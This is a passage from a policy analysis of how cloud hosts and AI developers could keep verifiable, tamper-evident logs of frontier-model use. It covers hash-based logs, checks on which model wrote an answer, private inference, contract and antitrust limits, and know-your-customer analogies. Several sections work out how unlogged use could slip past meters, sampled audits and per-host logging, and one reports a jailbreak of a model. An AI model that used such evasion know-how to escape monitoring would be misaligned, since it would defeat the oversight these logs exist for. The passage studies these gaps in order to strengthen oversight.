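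These sums are tiny next to the price of the queries. A million queries to Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $112,000 at Anthropic's November list prices, if each has 9,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. Even a host with a billion queries a day would need only 30 hashes for an inclusion proof, and its 1.2 petabytes of text would cost around $28,000 a month to store. The cost of storage therefore doesn't justify keeping no log, though security, staff and legal exposure would cost far more than the disks.

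The hashes can also outlast the text. After a host deletes a prompt on day 30, the hash still proves that an entry existed, though no one can recover the prompt from it. If a copy of the prompt turns up elsewhere, the hash can confirm that it matches, provided that someone also kept the random number.

### What the hosts already sell

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell several tools that protect logs, mainly so that companies can satisfy their own auditors. These tools have all existed for years.

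| Tool | What it protects | Who signs | Whom the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail log-file validation | Files listing calls to AWS services | AWS | AWS, to have recorded every call |
| Write-once storage (all three hosts) | Any stored file, until a set date | Nobody | The host, to enforce the lock |
| Azure Confidential Ledger | Any record that a customer's software submits | The ledger's own key, kept inside protected hardware | The chip maker, Microsoft's code and whoever submits the records |
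| Google Cloud Audit Logs | Entries about administrative actions and, if switched on, access to data | Nobody, in the ordinary service | Google |

CloudTrail records who called which AWS service and when, but not the text of prompts. With validation switched on, AWS produces a signed digest file every hour. Each digest contains the hashes of that hour's log files and a link to the previous digest, forming a hash chain. A customer can then detect a changed or deleted log file. But if AWS failed to record a call, the signature would still be valid for the incomplete file. AWS's *Data protection*, a guide for Bedrock customers, recommends setting up CloudTrail logging but does not require it.

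Write-once storage stops people from deleting files before a chosen date. In the strictest mode of Amazon's version, even the customer's most senior administrator cannot shorten that period. This would help against an official who wants to delete records afterwards, but it can preserve a false record just as well.

Azure Confidential Ledger is the closest thing to a ready-made verifiable log that a cloud host sells. It arranges records in a Merkle tree and returns a signed receipt for each one. The software runs in a sealed part of the processor, which Microsoft designed so that its own administrators could not alter the records. But the ledger contains only what another program sends to it, so a usage log would be complete only if the model service sent every query.

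Google always logs administrative actions, but logging of ordinary model queries is off by default. Google says log entries are immutable, but customers cannot verify this with a signature.

All four tools still depend heavily on trusting the host, and on Bedrock nobody else has a copy of the logs to compare. According to AWS's guide, models run in accounts that its Bedrock team owns and model developers cannot enter, so the developers have no access to the logs there. This is good for customers' privacy, but it also prevents the most obvious outside party from checking the logs.

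### Anthropic's "tamper-proof" log

Anthropic claims that a "tamper-proof" log records each time its staff read a retained conversation, and that reviewers cannot suppress or change the entry. This claim is about individual reviewers, so even if it is true, Anthropic as a company might still be able to alter the log.

Anthropic has since given some customers a way to test part of it. Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, as of 22 November 2026, describes a feature that sends eligible customers a record each time an Anthropic employee views their content. Each customer's records also go into a Merkle-style transparency log, still in beta, and the customer can check inclusion and consistency proofs on its own computers. In June, the document described the records but no proofs.

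A customer can test whether an event that Anthropic reported is in the log, and whether Anthropic has rewritten the log since. An outside auditor could do the same with the customer's help. Neither can test whether an employee looked at a conversation without producing an event. Anthropic builds event logging into the internal tools that can reach the content, so a tool that its engineers forgot or deliberately left out would produce no entry.

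Customers who encrypt their data with their own key have one independent clue, because their cloud provider's records show when Anthropic used the key. A view with no key use around the same time would look odd. But customers can't count views this way, because Anthropic's systems keep keys ready for short periods, so one use of a key may cover several views.

The entry gives the employee's department and a reason, but never a name, and may arrive up to two business days late. The feature does not cover Bedrock, the Google-managed service or Microsoft Foundry. Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* describes a similar service covering Google's own staff, with entries that give the time, the reason and details such as the employee's location.

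Anthropic now gives customers a signed, append-only log that records its employees reading customers' prompts. The log doesn't cover anyone's use of Claude, but it weakens any argument that it is impractical for a frontier developer to keep such a log on its own staff. The same design could cover queries by Anthropic's staff, though an outsider would then need some way to find any that were left out.

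### Finding what the keeper left out

A Merkle tree cannot reveal an entry that the software never wrote.

Chrome solved this for certificates by requiring proof of logging before it accepts them. The equivalent for AI would be software that releases an answer only after an independent log returns a receipt. Anthropic already sells something similar. Its inference hooks, which left beta in October, hold a prompt from a Claude Enterprise user until a server chosen by the user's organisation allows or denies it. That server could easily log each prompt before replying. If a ministry pointed the hook at an auditor's server that did this, its employees could not use the products it covers without their prompts being logged.

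But the ministry's administrators control the hook, including the setting for what happens when the server fails to reply, and Anthropic controls the software that waits for the reply. This works for an organisation that wants to monitor its staff, but monitoring its leaders would require someone else to control that setting.

Auditors could also send test queries while posing as ordinary customers, and later demand proof that each one is in the log. If a keeper omitted 1% of queries at random, 300 tests would catch at least one omission about 95% of the time. But a dishonest keeper would instead omit one office's queries and log everyone else's, including the auditor's, and no number of tests from other accounts would reveal that.

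Customers could use their own records to check the log, but not all of them would report a gap. Every answer from Anthropic's API carries an identifier, so a bank that stored its identifiers could check that all of them appear in the log. The bank would have reason to complain if any were missing, but a customer using the model to plot harm would not. When customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, an Anthropic option described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a suspect may even be the one keeping it.

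A leaked document might reveal a gap in the logs. Anthropic puts a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in text from its newest models. If a leaked document had the watermark but matched no log entry, that would suggest somebody used Claude without the use being logged. An investigator would need the document to leak largely unedited and enough of the log's text to search for it.

### Comparing logs with meters

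Unlogged queries still use machines, and sometimes they still produce a bill. An auditor could compare the log with those other records.

Comparing the logs with customers' bills is simpler. Since October, Anthropic has offered customers reports of tokens and cost by model, key and user. If the log of a million queries contains 1 billion answer tokens but customers were billed for 1.03 billion, the 3% gap needs explaining, though the cause may be harmless. For instance, Anthropic bills some refused requests and not others, and developers bill for hidden reasoning that the customer never sees in full.

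A bill is also weak evidence, because the same company usually writes the bill and the log. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IMMACULATE* that a false token count leaves no trace in the answer, so a customer cannot spot it from outside. They are concerned with overcharging, but a developer's own executives who use a model secretly may receive no bill at all.

Machine time is harder to avoid. Suppose, using an invented round figure, that one accelerator (a chip that runs AI models) writes 1,000 tokens a second when serving many users. That is 3.6 million tokens an hour, so the billion logged tokens should take about 278 accelerator hours. If the host's meter shows 300 hours, 22 hours are unexplained.

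However, the auditor does not know the exact speed. If the true figure could be 20% higher or lower, the logged answers account for between 231 and 347 hours. The meter reading is then consistent with an honest log, but also with up to 69 hours of secret use. At the faster speed, that much use would produce about 300 million tokens a day, the output of nearly 70 AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second around the clock.

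A 20% margin is fairly reasonable. Chips process prompts three to five times faster than they generate answers, according to earlier work cited in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), so the hours needed depend on the mix of long prompts and long answers. Anthropic also offers a faster mode that runs at up to 2.5 times the normal speed, and charges a fortieth of the usual input price for some prompt text it has recently processed. Better measurement might cut the margin to 2%. Even then, four or five agents could go undetected with the meter showing exactly 278 hours.

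Larger hosts can hide larger secret workloads. A plot using a thousand agents would write 4.3 billion tokens a day, four times the whole log in this example, and anyone comparing the totals would see it. At a host with a billion queries a day, the same plot would be 0.4% of the traffic. Auditors could instead compare usage machine by machine, since a secret workload that fills a few machines would stand out, but the plotters could respond by spreading the work thinly across many machines.

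The comparison is even weaker on a rented cluster, because the machines do more than answer queries. A developer that rents 10,000 accelerators has 240,000 accelerator hours a day. The thousand agents need about 1,200 of those hours, or 0.5%, which the developer can record as a training experiment or a safety test. The host sees busy machines either way, and the agents' text, roughly 17 gigabytes, would be too small to stand out in the cluster's network traffic. To close this gap, the host would need to verify the developer's account of its training and research as well as its log of queries.

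Meters are therefore useful for catching a large unlogged service or a developer that has stopped logging altogether, but they are poor at catching a few people using a model quietly. Much of the proposal is motivated by that second case.

### Did the logged model write the logged answer?

The model name in a log matters because, on Bedrock, a query to Fable 5 leaves stored text and a query to Opus 4.8 doesn't. A dishonest host could run Fable and record Opus.

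Most research addresses the opposite fraud, in which a provider charges for a good model and runs a cheaper one. This does seem to happen, though some mismatches may be honest mistakes. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the reference version. *One Token Is Enough* proposes asking innocuous everyday questions many times and comparing the pattern of one-token answers with the claimed model's.

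Tests of this kind need only ordinary access, but they can wrongly flag honest providers. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises several of them for comparing a service with the claimed model in only one configuration, which makes a legitimate change of settings look like a model substitution. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) argues that many stricter methods assume access that hosted services do not give. It proposes that a trusted auditor hold secret test material and examine only the summaries of a model's reasoning that users can see.

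DiFR is better suited to checking a log after the event. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If the log records the prompt, the answer and the seed, a verifier with the same model can repeat the calculation and check whether the model would have chosen each logged token.

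Rerunning a prompt does not reliably reproduce the same answer, because tiny rounding differences accumulate. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which running one prompt 1,000 times through the same software, with no randomness in the choice of tokens, produced 80 different answers. They propose that a verifier follow the logged answer token by token and measure how far each logged token's score falls below that of the verifier's highest-scoring token. With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs on different hardware.

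Tests of the method covered three openly available models, with about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. Within 300 tokens of output, the method separated the correct model from a crudely compressed copy almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Subtler compression typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method performed poorly on the smallest changes when the verifier's and provider's hardware differed, especially for the largest model. A second version, which also stores a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens to detect crude compression. However, a provider could write any text, run it through the model afterwards and obtain a valid fingerprint, so this version does not prove that the model wrote the text.

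These results are encouraging for usage logs. Recording the seed adds almost no overhead, and an entry whose answer came from a different model should be quick to detect. But the verifier needs the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues say that outsiders cannot use the method on models with private weights, such as Claude and GPT. For those models, only the developer and, in a managed model service, the host could run the test. A regulator could check a sample only if one of them ran the test under supervision or supplied the weights to a secure facility.

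IMMACULATE does not require the developer to hand over the model's weights. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment, a sealed fingerprint of the model. An auditor poses as a customer, sends random queries, then demands a mathematical proof that the committed model produced the answers. The server cannot tell these queries from other customers', so a server that cheats on a sizeable share of its traffic is likely to be caught. In Guo and colleagues' worked example, the server cheats on 10% of queries and the test catches only 1% of false answers. About 3,000 audited queries then give a 95% chance of catching the server, and the extra load on the service is around 1%.

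The 10% figure assumes that the company cheats to save money, which means cheating often. A company helping one minister might cheat on only one query in 100,000, and catching that would take about 30 million audited queries under the same formula. Even that many wouldn't work, because the auditor sees only answers to its own queries and the server could treat the minister's account differently. Guo and colleagues also exclude cheating that raises the provider's costs, which seems to leave out the case where the provider runs a stronger model than the one recorded.

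Proving every answer would remove the need for sampling, but it is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a fairly small model, after 986 seconds of preparation. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would need more than 18 days of proving and about 23 days of preparation.

### Private inference

Some customers want the host to see less. Encryption normally protects a prompt in transit and in storage, but the machines must decrypt it to run the model, and the host could read it then. Private inference is meant to hide the prompt even at that stage.

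Confidential computing generally works by running the model in a sealed area of the hardware that the operator cannot inspect. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software obtains an attestation, signed by the hardware, that gives the hash of the program inside. If the hash matches a program the customer trusts, the software encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed area can read it. The answer returns the same way.

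OpenAI was testing a service of this kind with a few customers in late November 2026. Metz reports for Bloomberg in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the service would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI while the company's technology processes them. The Russian site iXBT describes it as confidential computing in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) and compares it with Apple's handling of Siri requests in the cloud. There is no date for a wider launch. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* that OpenAI has not disclosed the technical details, the customers or the price. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% for confidential computing on one Nvidia chip, and note that extending the approach to chips such as Google's and Amazon's would require expensive redesign.

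A log of hashes could still work with private inference. The program in the sealed area could hash the prompt, the answer and a random number together, add the account, model, time and number of tokens, sign the entry and send it to an outside log. Neither OpenAI nor the log's operator would see the text.

Private inference could even make the log more complete. An ordinary host can change its software without telling anyone, but with private inference the hardware attests to which program is running. If that program releases an answer only after the log returns a receipt, an outsider who has read the code and checked the attestation knows that the sealed service cannot answer a request without logging it. Apple already publishes the software for its private cloud in a public append-only log, so that its devices send data only to machines running a published version. Logging usage as well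 would go further, and OpenAI has announced no plan to do so.

The attestation covers only the machines that provide it. A developer with the weights could run a second copy on ordinary machines, and the sealed service's log would not record it. Anyone relying on the log would also have to trust the chip maker and trust that the hardware can resist tampering by someone with physical access, who may be the person under suspicion.

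The remaining difficulty is who has the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a companion system in August called Private Safety Processing, in which automated software looks for misuse across related queries and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of an alert. Customers decide whether to share the content. This is reasonable for a law firm protecting its clients, but an official plotting a coup would refuse to share the text or delete it. The hash would then prove that he had sent a query at a particular time, but nobody could find out what he had asked. To prevent this, the sealed program could also store an encrypted copy that opens only with keys from, say, both a court and an independent auditor. Customers who bought private inference so that nobody else could read their prompts would probably object.

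## Do the hosts have the contractual power to insist?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could impose a logging condition on ordinary customers within weeks, because they write the terms and can change them. They have much less power over frontier AI developers, who negotiate their own contracts and rent machines from several suppliers.

### What an ordinary customer agrees to

Anyone who opens an Amazon Web Services account accepts its standard contract, the Customer Agreement. In the version of 1 June 2026, AWS (2026) reserves the right to change the contract "at any time by posting a revised version" on its website. The new terms apply once posted, and customers accept them by continuing to use the services. Customers must also follow AWS's current technical guides, so AWS could also bind them by putting a logging condition in a user guide.

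AWS revises its terms often. ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms* (2026) counts 13 material changes in the 115 days to 2 September, about one every nine days. In the latest, AWS deferred to the service documentation for the details of customers' consent to abuse detection on certain Anthropic models.

The main obstacle is AWS's promise to give at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues "a material functionality" that a customer is using. A hospital that has long run Claude Opus 4.8 with nothing stored could argue that zero data retention is such a functionality. AWS could reply that it had only changed a setting, or rely on its exceptions for emergencies, risks of harm and legal duties. Customers could not make the hospital's argument about a new model, such as Fable 5 in June, because no customer has ever had it without the log.

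The Service Terms that AWS (2026) published on 11 May also require customers to hand over material about their content "as reasonably requested by us to verify your compliance". AWS defines content broadly enough to cover prompts and answers. But the customer chooses what to hand over, and a customer that kept no records has little to provide. The clause is therefore better suited to investigating a particular suspect than to logging every customer's usage.

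AWS promises not to disclose customers' content to any government or third party unless the law requires it, so it would have to change that promise, or get each customer's consent, before an independent auditor could read prompts. A log of accounts, times and hashes would be easier to introduce, because AWS's terms treat data about how a customer uses a service separately from the customer's content and restrict the usage data less.

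AWS can suspend an account "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer is in material breach, poses a security risk or could expose somebody to liability. ConductAtlas shows the same clause in the version dated 14 August. AWS can also close any account for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can close an account immediately if a supplier of the underlying technology requires a change, or "to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities", so it need not wait for a government order.

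Large customers often negotiate their own agreements, and a bank or a ministry may have removed some of these rights.

### When hosts have cut customers off

On 9 January 2021, three days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, Amazon Web Services (AWS) told Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, that it would suspend the company's account just before midnight the next day. AWS said it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts encouraging violence over the previous weeks, and that Parler had no effective way of removing them. Parler sued, arguing among other things that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein declined to order AWS to restore the service. She thought Parler was unlikely to win its contract claim, because the contract let AWS act immediately against a customer in breach and Parler had not denied being in breach.

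The judge was ruling on emergency relief before any trial, but her decision suggests that a US court will let a host use its suspension clause quickly. AWS decided on its own to suspend Parler, based on public posts. It would rarely have evidence like that about a customer's prompts. Parler was back online with a smaller host in about five weeks.

Microsoft took longer to act against an Israeli military unit, and depended on journalists. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 6 August the Guardian reported that a military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look again, and disabled some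 of the unit's storage and AI services on 25 September, 50 days after the article.

Microsoft's investigators could see the company's own business records, including financial statements, emails and internal documents. Those records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, neither the company nor its lawyers opened the ministry's files. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Smith was describing a promise, not a technical barrier, and Microsoft's accounts leave open whether it was technically able to read the files. It cannot, however, see software that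 customers run on their own servers or the ministry's work on other companies' clouds.

The Microsoft case suggests that a log recording only accounts, times and volumes may not be enough to reveal misuse. Microsoft presumably had its billing and storage records in May, when it found nothing wrong, and similar records supported the reporters' story in September, after they had told the company what to look for. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites leaked documents that put Israeli military data on the Dutch servers at 11,500 terabytes. That much data would be obvious on a bill, but Microsoft couldn't tell from the volume alone that it consisted of phone calls.

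The host's staff may also withhold information from their managers. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, describes a Microsoft inquiry into whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's chief left in May 2026.

Cutting off the unit may not have stopped the surveillance. Microsoft acknowledges reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud, which the Guardian's sources identified as Amazon's. Microsoft has since promised an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts, but neither gives it a better view of what its customers do.

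The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was faster still, but the US government ordered it, not Amazon. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026).

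Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written directive arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

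The directive used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes it as the first known time the US has used those powers in this way. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone and asked AWS to do the same. AWS's standard contract already allowed for changes required by a supplier and for government requests.

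Amazon believed it had found a security risk in a model it was selling. It raised the concern with the developer and then with the government, and neither Fortune nor Axios reports that it withdrew the model on its own authority.

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, and in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) Anthropic promised to restore it on the three clouds "as quickly as possible". *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the clouds followed "soon after". If Classmethod is right that Fable 5 returned to Bedrock on 1 July, customers there went without it for 19 days.

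Anthropic disputed the reason for the withdrawal. When it repeated Amazon's test, several older models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could write the one exploit in the report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, thought the government's response was disproportionate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

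A host can stop serving a frontier model within hours. In June, one did so because officials demanded it, based on evidence that the developer and at least one outside expert considered weak. A logging condition that depended on officials' orders would do little to constrain officials.

### What the developers have signed

Developers buy computing in such quantities that they negotiate their own contracts, and the published terms mostly concern money, ownership and exclusivity.

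| Partnership | What the developer has agreed to buy | The host's stake in the developer | May the developer use other clouds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $250 billion of Azure services, agreed in October 2025 | About 27% in October 2025 | Yes, though Azure normally gets new products first |
| Amazon and Anthropic | More than $100 billion over ten years | Notes and nonvoting shares valued at $74 billion in April 2026, with $5 billion invested since | Yes |
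| Google and Anthropic | Reportedly $200 billion over five years | Reportedly about 14% | Yes |

Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider and later had the right to match rivals' offers of computing. It gave up that right in October 2025, and in April 2026 the two companies agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

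The Amazon figures come from Fortune's (2026) article on Anthropic's planned share sale. Amazon had also committed to invest up to $20 billion more. It holds nonvoting shares and loans that convert into shares. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) finds from Amazon's filings that the loans are converting into nonvoting shares too. Amazon's investment therefore gives it no shareholder vote on how Anthropic logs its staff's activity.

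The Google figures are the least certain. They come from Parameter, an investment news site, which also reports that Google's parent company has pledged to invest up to $40 billion. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts Anthropic's disclosed commitments to Amazon, Google and a third supplier at about $145 billion in total, less than the $200 billion reported for Google alone. Either the larger sum is newer or Anthropic had not disclosed it.

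None of these published terms gives a host the right to see a developer's own queries or to make its service conditional on how the developer logs them. The closest term is in the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which gave Microsoft the right, until 2030 at the latest, to use research that included models OpenAI intended only for internal use. It did not entitle Microsoft to see who at OpenAI ran such a model, or when.

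The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has seen more of the contracts than the public has. In January 2024 it ordered Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later, its staff reported that the hosts had obtained equity in the developers and a share of their revenue, along with some rights to be consulted, to exercise control and to limit the developers' dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The hosts also received sensitive technical and financial information that other companies could not get.

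These rights could support a logging condition. A host that receives confidential reports on a model's performance could also ask for one on internal use, and a host with a right to be consulted could raise the subject before a release. But the staff described information that helps an investor or business partner, not a right to inspect prompts. Their evidence also predates the looser Microsoft terms and most of Anthropic's present commitments. The full contracts may contain something closer to a logging condition, but no company has announced one.

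If a developer's contract resembles the standard one, the host has promised not to inspect what the developer runs. Under AWS's ordinary terms, whatever a customer runs on rented machines is the customer's content, which AWS may use only to provide the service or to obey the law. Amazon would probably have to renegotiate its agreement with Anthropic to require logging.

### Could one host insist alone?

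A single host can insist on usage logs for outside customers, but customers who object may be able to buy the same model from another host. For example, an official who uses OpenAI's models can leave less of a record by choosing Amazon over Google.

Which company can insist also depends on the developer. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic accounts for itself as the seller and the clouds as distribution channels, whereas OpenAI treats Microsoft as the seller of models bought through Azure. These accounting choices are weak evidence of contractual power, but they are consistent with Anthropic setting the retention rule for its own models while Microsoft sets the monitoring terms for OpenAI's.

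The usual objection to a host insisting alone is that the developer would go elsewhere. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also has a contract worth up to $45 billion to use Colossus, a computing complex built by Elon Musk's xAI, and a deal reported at $6.8 billion with CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon in November 2025, days after Microsoft gave up its right to match rival offers.

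Moving a whole business to another host is still hard. Amazon and Google each design their own AI chips, and engineers must rework software written for one company's chips before it runs well on the other's. A developer that left Amazon would probably still owe much of the $100 billion. Large blocks of spare chips are also scarce. The FTC's staff warned that the partnerships could make it more expensive for developers to switch.

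These costs give a host some leverage, mostly before it signs. Once Amazon has promised ten years of capacity, Anthropic can hold it to the agreed terms, and Amazon may breach the contract if it adds a condition in the third year. By contrast, either side can leave the Colossus contract on 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. That supplier could demand logging and credibly threaten to leave within three months, but Anthropic could leave just as quickly. A host's best opportunity to demand logging is when a developer wants something new, such as a larger cluster or the next instalment of an investment.

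However, a developer can avoid a log without moving its whole business. The thousand plotting agents in the earlier example would keep only about 50 chips busy full-time, so a developer could rent 50 chips elsewhere and leave its training runs and millions of customers with the strict host. Amazon's leverage over a $100 billion contract would then be of little use, because the agents would be running on another company's chips.

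A host's contract could require logging wherever the model runs, not just on the host's own machines. Amazon, for example, might rent Anthropic a cluster only if Anthropic logged all internal use of its models, wherever they ran. A contract can contain such a promise, and an employee who knew of a breach could report it. But Amazon couldn't check machines in a rival's data centers, and Anthropic would have to tell one supplier about its work with the others.

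The supplier may not be a cloud company. According to capefearadvisors, a financing vehicle with about $35 billion of debt bought chips from Google and leases them to Anthropic. Unless Google operates those machines or kept some rights over them, a logging condition would have to go into the lease. A lender mainly cares about receiving the rent, and it may have no engineers who could examine a log.

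### Could three hosts insist together?

If Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to refuse unlogged use, a developer would have much more trouble finding a host that didn't require logs. It could still use smaller suppliers or its own data centres, and the agreement could break competition law.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A group boycott is an agreement between competitors not to deal with someone. Courts condemn some boycotts automatically and judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to condemn a boycott automatically without evidence that the group had market power or exclusive access to something competitors needed.

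The three hosts might fail that test. They received roughly 60% of global spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, by Synergy Research's estimates, and each also sells AI models of its own. OpenAI or Anthropic could complain that its rivals had agreed to raise its costs and inspect its research. The hosts would reply that developers have other suppliers, and that logging costs very little compared with the computing.

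Good intentions would not be a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, and the engineers lost. In *Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists who had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers argued that they were protecting patients, and they also lost.

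A logging agreement would stop the hosts from competing on privacy, though it would not fix prices. Zero data retention is a selling point, and InfoQ quoted a German user who expected the June retention rule to be a deal breaker for many European companies. A court would ask why the hosts had to agree to withdraw zero data retention everywhere, and whether a narrower rule would have worked, such as logging only the most capable models and hiding the text.

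Courts are more tolerant of technical standards when the body that writes them has fair procedures. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court held that steel producers could be liable for packing a standards meeting to keep plastic products out of an electrical code. It would be safer for an independent body, open to developers and customers, to define a verifiable log, and for each host to decide separately whether to require it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are already working with Anthropic on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, but a joint promise to refuse service would carry much more legal risk than an agreement on how to describe a danger.

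The hosts can also end up with the same rule without agreeing with each other, which happened with Anthropic's retention rule. Courts usually judge terms between a supplier and its distributors more leniently than agreements between rivals. But an appeals court ruled against Toys "R" Us in 2000 because the retailer had persuaded toy makers to restrict sales to warehouse clubs, each on the understanding that the others would do the same. Anthropic would run a similar risk if it won Amazon's consent by assuring it that Google had agreed. Anthropic also has no reason to use this route against its own executives.

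One host may legally copy another's logging rule as long as they haven't agreed to act together. Parler alleged that Amazon had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor, but Judge Rothstein found very little evidence of this. Amazon could announce a logging condition and hope that Microsoft and Google followed, though it would risk losing customers if they didn't.

European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts some whose benefits outweigh the harm. To qualify, an agreement must give customers a fair share of the benefits, impose only indispensable restrictions, and leave real competition in place. The hosts would have trouble showing that customers receive a fair share, because preventing the secret use of powerful AI benefits society more than the customers who give up privacy.

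The hosts could act together more safely by asking for a law. Under the Supreme Court's *Noerr* doctrine (1961), US competition law does not punish rivals for lobbying jointly, even for a rule that would hurt their competitors. If Congress then required every provider of large-scale computing to refuse unlogged use, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would be obeying a statute, and smaller suppliers would have to obey it too.

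## What do know-your-customer rules show about hosts as gatekeepers?

Laws already require banks to refuse some customers. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 require banks to identify their customers, a duty called know your customer (KYC). A bank opening an account for a person must collect a name, address, date of birth and identification number, then verify them, usually against a passport or driving licence. It must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes. It must also have written rules for when to refuse an applicant whose identity it can't establish, and when to close an account it opened before finishing its checks.

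People can hide behind a business customer, so banks must also identify the people who ultimately own or control it. They must check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes these duties and proposes something similar for cloud companies.

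US banks also may not hold accounts for foreign shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere and no regulated parent. They must take reasonable steps to stop other foreign banks from passing a shell bank's payments through the accounts those banks hold with them. Foreign banks need accounts at US banks to move dollars, so a bank in Beirut or Riga has a reason to check its own customers even though no American official supervises it.

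These rules had little effect until they were enforced. Egan and Heim report that regulators ignored breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Some customers responded by splitting large cash transactions into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold. This practice, called structuring, is now itself a crime.

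Compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, and it also harms some people who have done nothing wrong. A bank that earns little from one type of customer and fears a large fine may drop all of them, a practice bankers call de-risking. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, about half of the banking authorities and three-quarters of the large international banks reported a decline in accounts held for foreign banks. In February 2015, Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of companies that sent money from the US to Somalia, where many families lived on those payments.

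A logging condition with heavy penalties could have a similar effect. A host might decide that checking a small university or a human rights group in a poor country was not worth the trouble, but work hard to keep a developer that spends billions.

### Proposals to copy KYC for computing

Egan and Heim want the US government to require companies that supply computing power to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The requirement would apply only to customers whose total use passes a threshold, which they suggest setting initially at the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4. When they made the proposal, that would have covered a handful of models. The host would identify the customer and its owners, ask what the computing was for, keep records of access it granted or denied, and report high-risk customers to the government.

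Suppose a start-up rents a few hundred chips and keeps adding more. The host multiplies the hours it has billed by the speed of the chips to get a running total of calculations. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, so the identity checks can begin early. If the start-up reaches the threshold without completing the checks, the host cuts off its access.

Most cases would be simpler, because few customers come near the threshold by accident. An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, and the host may already make similar checks to make sure it gets paid.

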